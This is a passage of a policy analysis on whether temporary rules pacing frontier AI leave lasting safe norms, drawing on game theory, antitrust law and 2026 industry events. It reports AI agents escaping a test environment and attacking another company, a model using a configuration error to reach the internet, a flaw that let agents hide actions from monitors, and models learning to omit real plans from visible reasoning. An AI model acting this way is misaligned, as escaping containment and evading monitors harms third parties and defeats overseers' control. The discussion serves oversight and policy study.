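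Military value may matter most, and it tempts governments as well as companies. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on which countries have reached agreements, and finds AI harder to control, partly because the same systems bring both economic and military power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause. In the main example, each values control over advanced AI four times as highly as everything else it gains by surviving. Both would rather pause together than race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing in secret, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan says that no evidence supports these values. Still, a government that values such control anything like this highly might be tempted to break its own rule, whereas Basu and Van's government had nothing to gain by sending children back to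 work.

### The overhang argument

In a labour market, a longer ban gives wages more time to adjust, but a longer pause in AI may be harder to end well. Chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back, and the first to resume can use all the improvements at once. Critics of a pause call this an overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, presents it mainly as a safety problem. Gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple systems, and a pause would replace it with a sudden jump. The overhang also makes a norm harder to sustain because it makes resuming more tempting, so g in the base example grows while the rule is in force.

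Chips would very likely keep accumulating even if nobody could train a new frontier model on them. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and strong customer demand would give these companies good reason to keep building data centres.

Gan's two-country model assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout a pause. A country that is six months behind and secretly resumes development on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7. The visible gap has not changed, but after two years the leader has less than half as long to respond. As that time shrinks, the countries need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's main example the cost outweighs the benefits of the pause after about 19 months.

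Algorithmic improvements could also accumulate during a pause. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A limit of eight high-end chips would also have allowed about half of them. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of what it was. If this continued through a two-year pause, the requirement would fall to about a ninth.

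A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Among improvements that took significant computation, the amount used also grew about two and a half times a year, so a cap could hold back more of them in future. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats new algorithms as the product of experiments, so less computing power means fewer new algorithms. In its illustrative forecast, slower growth in computing power delays by four years the arrival of AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time. The forecast assumes that AI doesn't start to improve its own software rapidly without more chips. A pause that restricted large experiments as well as final training runs would therefore leave a smaller overhang.

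Another reply is that developers can use the extra chips for safety. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that if computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that would have used half of its computing power to develop new systems can start a year later and develop them at the same speed with an eighth. It can use the difference for safety research. But it may not do so after the pause, because a lab in a race has reason to use the difference to go faster.

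The most important reply is that safety methods also accumulate. Methods that make careful development cheaper raise the payoff from safe conduct and can offset the growing prize. Suppose g is 0.5 when a pause begins and rises by 0.5 a year. The table shows the tipping threshold when the pause ends, by the length of the pause in years and by how much safety research adds to a safe firm's earnings each year.

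| Length of pause | Prize (g) | Safety research adds nothing | Adds 0.25 a year | Adds 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 years | 2.5 | No safe equilibrium | 80% | 40% |

Without progress on safety, a pause of more than three years eliminates the equilibrium it was meant to reach. But if safety research adds as much each year as the overhang does, a longer pause strengthens the norm.

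But some safety methods mainly make careless development less dangerous, which raises the payoff from risky conduct too. In Gan's model of racing labs, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace. Because they race faster in response, the chance falls only to 66 per cent. The world is still safer, but the labs have less reason to hold back.

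Some participants in the 2023 debate over pausing AI development wanted to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced systems to study. Others worried that a pause might never end. The longer a pause lasts, the stronger the case against lifting it for someone who fears a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so a temporary rule could become permanent, or last until it collapsed.

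### Imitators and newcomers

Newcomers also do more harm to a norm in AI than in Basu and Van's labour market, because a single new AI developer can break it. Followers are not far behind the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months.

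The lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, warns that standard tests give an incomplete picture because they don't use the specialised coding tools that the models were trained to use. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

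So the developers who have to keep a norm may not be the ones who followed the rule. Suppose a rule binds five leading firms for three years, and by the end three newcomers have reached the same level without ever adopting the safe practice. Each of the original firms now has seven rivals, of which only four are safe. That is 57 per cent, below the threshold of 60 per cent in the base example, so the original firms return to risky conduct too. (This counts each newcomer as much as a leader, which may overstate its influence.)

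Followers with a four-month lag could take longer than four months to catch up during a pause, because they may owe much of their progress to copying and have less to copy as they get closer. In Gan's two-country model, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, which is why it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If it started at the same speed but relied entirely on its own research, it would need only six months.

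Fast imitation increases the number of developers who could break a norm, but it also gives the leaders less reason to break it, because they gain less from getting ahead. In Gan's model of racing labs, a four-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by only about 1.35, compared with 2.5 for a full year. If every lab in the model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out and help foreign rivals. The model also covers only the loss of control over AI, and not what people might do with dangerous systems that anyone can download.

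### Where AI has the advantage

Some differences help a temporary rule. Frontier developers are few, and they watch one another closely. In Gan's model of racing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. With fewer labs, each bears a larger share of the danger that it creates and has fewer rivals from which to win the prize. (This assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs.)

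Each lapse is also more serious when there are few firms. If one of five firms returns to risky conduct, 75 per cent of each other firm's rivals are still safe. That is enough to sustain safe conduct in the base example, but not if the prize for breaking ranks is 1.5, which raises the threshold to 86 per cent. In an industry of 51 firms, a single lapse would leave the safe share at 98 per cent.

The same few developers also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did before. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, restraint could hold even if firms took 13 periods to notice a breach. Dasdan doubts that repetition will help, arguing that cooperation in repeated games requires patient players, a game that never ends and perfectly observable actions, but these conditions are stricter than necessary.

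Dasdan has a stronger point about the end of the race, which has no equivalent in a labour market. A developer that expects to win outright has little to fear from its rivals' later response. If there is a one in five chance each period that the race ends, after which past conduct no longer matters, the longest delay at which restraint can hold falls from 13 periods to 4.

Developers also share a hazard. Each benefits from general restraint and endangers itself by abandoning it, whereas employers of children had only profits to lose from a ban. Suppose a firm that abandons restraint in the base example has a one in ten chance of losing everything. Its expected payoff is then 0.9 × (4 + g), and all-safe remains an equilibrium for a prize g of up to about 2.7 instead of 2. If the chance is one in four, the limit rises to 4.

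This works only if developers believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several leading AI firms voiced support for pacing in September 2026, which is consistent with that belief. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also support a rule that bound everyone. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who say that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits, which would give those firms a reason to support it whatever they thought of the danger.

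### A general pause and a narrow rule

In a general pause, developers give up speed itself, which has no substitute. A rule against one narrow practice can be much easier to sustain if the practice has a close substitute. Suppose some developers build models that reason in a form people can't read, and models that reason in ordinary language perform almost as well. Developers would lose little under a ban on unreadable reasoning, and a developer that went back to it after the ban would gain only the small difference between the two methods. If g is 0.2 for this practice, the tipping threshold is about 63 per cent, not far above its level without a prize, whereas if g is 3 for a general pause, there is no safe equilibrium.

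A narrow rule is also more likely than a general pause to weaken the incentive to return to the forbidden activity. During a general pause, chips and algorithms accumulate that are useful for the activity the rule forbids. During a ban on unreadable reasoning, developers would improve readable reasoning and build tools around it, while the banned method would not improve. By the end of the ban, the readable method might be better. Developers would then keep using it whatever their rivals did, so the rule could have a lasting effect even without a second equilibrium.

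In the 2023 debate, David Manheim cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can restrain a technology. Both bans are narrow, and other chemicals could do most of what CFCs did. Gan notes that nearly every country took part in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But that treaty is still in force, so it shows that countries will comply with a narrow rule, not that they would keep complying after its repeal. Dasdan lists the lack of substitutes as one reason AI is harder to control than weapons were. That seems right for advanced AI as a whole, but a single method of building or testing it may have several substitutes.

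How close a substitute has to be depends on how tight the race is. If a slightly better system takes most of the market, a developer can gain a lot by returning to the banned practice, even when the substitute is only 2 per cent worse. A substitute that is close today may also fall behind as AI advances. Before lifting a narrow rule, a government can compare systems built both ways under controlled conditions to check whether the substitute is still close enough. But a narrow rule leaves developers free to race in every other respect, so it does little to reduce dangers that come from the speed of development.

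## Enforcing a temporary AI rule, and what recent restraints show

A ban on unreadable reasoning would be hard to enforce by inspecting products, because two systems trained differently can behave alike. OpenAI, for example, has said it hides its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) from the automated graders that score the models in training. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, a model might learn to leave out its real plans, and anyone reading the reasoning to catch misconduct would miss them. Customers and rivals can't tell from the finished model whether OpenAI kept to this practice. An inspector would need the training code and the records of the training run.

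### What an inspector would have to see

A rule about the pace of development would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to that model. Neither would the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as government scrutiny of frontier models before public release.

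Factory inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. An inspector in a textile mill could see children at the machines but not how old they were, which is why American child-labour laws seem to have worked better in states that registered births. An AI inspector can see a data centre from the road and check how much electricity it uses, but the same chips can serve customers, run experiments or train a new model. The closest equivalent to a birth register would be a record that developers file before each large training run, giving its size and methods. Inspectors could compare this record with the computers' logs.

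Developers themselves don't always know what their systems are doing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which a model had access to tools. It has since extended the monitoring, and automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

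Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

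OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. This is a running cost, so a developer that dropped monitoring after a rule ended would keep saving money. OpenAI has also rebuilt its research systems so that an escaped agent can't get far. Much of that large expense is in the past, so a developer would save less by undoing the work. Better isolation should therefore outlast a rule more often than better monitoring.

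In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators such as METR should work inside frontier companies, with access much like an employee's. They could see training runs and internal use as well as products. But if they reported only to the company or a regulator, rivals would learn nothing, and after the rule ended it would be up to those rivals to notice a breach. In the models where developers can hide their capabilities, restraint can depend on how quickly rivals notice.

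OpenAI's announcements give a rough idea of how long it currently takes others to learn that a developer has resumed training. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October 2026, after a pause, and announced this on 23 October. A three-week delay is short enough to sustain restraint in most of the earlier examples. But OpenAI chose to make the announcement, and a developer that wanted to race in secret would not disclose that it had resumed training.

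### Rules that stop at the border

Chinese developers made Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, two of the open models that trail the leading American models by some months. An American rule on training would not bind these developers, and American inspectors can't enter their laboratories.

This limits how long one country can keep a rule. Suppose its developers are four months ahead, and the rule makes them work at half speed while foreign rivals continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after eight months. A complete pause would eliminate it in four. Foreign developers might take longer to catch up if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders. A government that cared a lot about the lead would have to lift the rule by the time the lead ran out, whether or not safe practices had become standard.

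A government can also set conditions that foreign developers must meet to sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, mentions this as a way to coordinate a rise in safety standards. But such conditions have little effect on a developer that sells only at home or keeps its best system for its own research. The American bill against imports made with child labour had the same weakness.

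Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a dilemma for governments that compete over AI. If some countries have lighter rules, companies can move their work there (regulatory arbitrage). If each country insists on its own rules, companies face a patchwork of requirements. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs and harmonise their rules, but thinks the high stakes will also push governments towards isolation.

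Clubs of countries would probably help less with AI than with labour standards. Basu proposed joint bans for countries in similar positions, but the United States would be risking its lead in AI and China its chance to catch up. A club that left out either country would impose only a partial ban, and some of the world's strongest developers would be outside it.

### Binding the right companies

A rule can also fail within one country if it binds the wrong companies. For many AI products, one firm develops a general-purpose model and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare or law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled the two firms as players in a game. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The second firm then adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two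 share the revenue. The government can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

A simplified version with invented numbers leaves out performance. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 8 in revenue, because customers pay more for safer products, and two firms split that revenue equally. Adding s units of safety costs a firm s². Without a rule, each firm adds 2 units, because a third would cost it another 5 and bring it only 4.

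| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3.5 in the final product | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 3 from the developer | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 from the developer and 8 in the final product | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe than it would have been without a rule, even though it requires less safety than the market already provides. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 3.5 whatever happens, so the developer adds no safety and leaves the specialist to provide all of it. Laufer and colleagues proved that weak rules can backfire in this way for a broad class of costs. This never happens when the rule binds only the developer.

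In the last row, both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Investing more is worthwhile for each firm because it knows the other must do so too, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe the rule as a commitment device. They compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example too the gains last only as long as the rule. If the government lifts it, the specialist and the developer both go back to adding 2 units.

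The two firms could keep the higher standard by writing it into their contract before the rule ends. Laufer and colleagues note that their rules can be read as contract terms missing from a simple revenue split. The standard would still need legal enforcement, but through the contract instead of a government rule. The main model has only one developer, so it can't show whether rival developers would race one another.

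### Antitrust law after the rule ends

Signing a contract like that would be much riskier for rival developers. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily fall into this group, because developers would be agreeing not to build and release products.

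A court might not accept safety as a defense. An American engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

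A legal rule avoids this problem while it is in force, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. After it lapses, a developer that stays careful by its own choice is still safe from this kind of claim, because it has made no agreement with the others. If developers promise one another to stay careful, someone could challenge the promise in court.

So antitrust law leaves room for the self-enforcing norm in the base example. It is a bigger obstacle in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where firms have to respond to one another's breaches, though they might do this without agreeing to it. But as Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause dependable, such as verification and consequences for leaving, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who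 tests models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one developer's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

Even in the base example, developers need some reassurance on the day the rule ends, and the obvious way to get it is to meet and compare plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses a 2014 policy under which American companies can share technical information about cyber threats without much legal risk. That policy doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which rivals would most want to know. A government could avoid this problem by having its own inspectors publish the information.

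Even public support for a norm can attract a lawsuit. Amodei published his proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, and asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. Six days later, a lawsuit accused their companies and Anthropic of an illegal deal. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the lawsuit claims that the coordination largely took place on the day of the essay, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. These are only allegations, but they give developers a reason to say less in public about norms they support.

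*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the European case against carmakers that colluded over emissions technology. That case suggests that an agreement to hold back technical progress can be unlawful in Europe too.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. His argument is plausible for shared tests and warnings about security flaws, but less so for joint limits on development.

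A narrower exemption might answer both concerns. An American law protects some joint research by competitors, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, through an open process with a time limit and regular review. A government planning to lift an AI rule could have such an exemption begin the day the rule ends. Developers could then openly agree to keep following it, and officials could end the arrangement if it became a way to keep out newcomers.

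### How recent restraints have fared

No government seems to have imposed a rule on the pace of frontier AI and then lifted it, so the best evidence comes from restraints that developers chose for themselves.

| Restraint | Kind | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause on its own | Pledge | No, Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's pause in summer 2026 | Practice | The pause in training ended after two weeks, but stricter security remained |
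| OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 | Practice | It ended after 11 days, but OpenAI kept models off the internet |
| Support for pacing, September 2026 | Proposal | Its joint limits depend on other developers and on antitrust law |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Pledge | Too early to tell |
| Hiding the chain of thought from graders | Practice | Outsiders can't easily check |

After giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. This change of position fits a coordination game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same offer. The offer requires little of the company while nobody else is pausing, and the company would be better off in a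 verified pause by everyone than in a race. So the offer is better evidence that Anthropic dislikes the race than that it would stay careful once verification ended.

OpenAI sacrificed more with its pauses, because it stopped work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped internal uses of its frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, then restored them one at a time. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Anthropic also paused some of its own training that summer.

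In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

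In both cases, the pause ended when OpenAI thought it had dealt with the immediate problem, but some of the new precautions stayed in place. This looks more like learning and investment than a shift between equilibria. OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to stop, and it seems to have acted because the danger came from its own systems. A developer whose agents break into another company can expect bad publicity and legal trouble whatever its rivals are doing. Being careful about such dangers may be the best choice even for a firm in a race.

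These pauses are much weaker evidence on whether a developer would give up speed for a year. The two training pauses lasted under four weeks in total, while the followers trail by months. It is also unclear how long the precautions will last. OpenAI still had strong reasons to keep them when it resumed training in October, because the FTC was investigating several AI companies and customers still remembered the attack.

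Existing law could keep up some of this pressure after a temporary rule ends. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering how to use current liability laws against AI companies that do wrong. If a developer has to pay for the damage its systems cause, it gains less from taking risks that other companies avoid. That would strengthen a norm, although no company could pay for a disaster on the scale that worries people most.

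On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for controls on AI systems but not for slower development. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and assign a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

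Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors get access to training and internal use, they could later provide the information that rivals need to sustain a norm. But they would have to publish enough for other developers to act on, and the Accord doesn't specify what they must test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. This would reverse the usual order of a temporary rule, because voluntary practice would come before the law.

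### Temporary rules that stay

So far the worry has been that safe conduct will end with the rule. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry, that a pause could continue indefinitely. (He is not the Barnett who counted improvements in training methods.) If it did, people could go without the benefits of advanced AI, including better medicine, long after the danger had passed.

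A temporary AI rule could be hard to repeal. An official who lifts it shortly before a disaster will get the blame, while nobody can identify the people who would have gained from an earlier repeal. If no disaster happens, supporters can credit the rule and opponents can call it unnecessary on the same evidence. Established developers may also come to like a rule that newcomers find hard to meet, and could end up lobbying to keep it. Employers of children, by contrast, had reason to fight a ban on child labor.

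One partial remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose a rule is needed for three years. If it has no end date, and the legislature has a one in ten chance of repealing it each year after that, it will last about ten years too long on average. If it instead expires every three years, with an even chance of renewal each time, it will last about three years too long on average.

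But legislatures often renew such laws. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. Congress made permanent most of the surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 that were about to expire. A sunset clause also gives developers a known end date, which can encourage a relapse. Keeping the inspectors and their published reports for a few more years would reduce this risk.

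An AI rule that the danger no longer justifies does harm mainly when developers would behave differently without it. If the rule has produced a self-enforcing norm, it could stay in force indefinitely, like Basu and Van's benign ban, and do no harm beyond the cost of inspections and paperwork.

If the rule sets a minimum standard, legislators can get some idea before a renewal vote of whether developers would stay careful without it. Suppose the rule requires 100 hours of outside testing before a large training run. If most developers do 200, the rule probably isn't what makes them careful, and letting it expire is a fairly small risk. If nearly all of them stop at 100, many would probably do less without the rule. The legislature would then have to decide whether the testing is still worth the cost and, if so, openly renew the rule as a lasting one.
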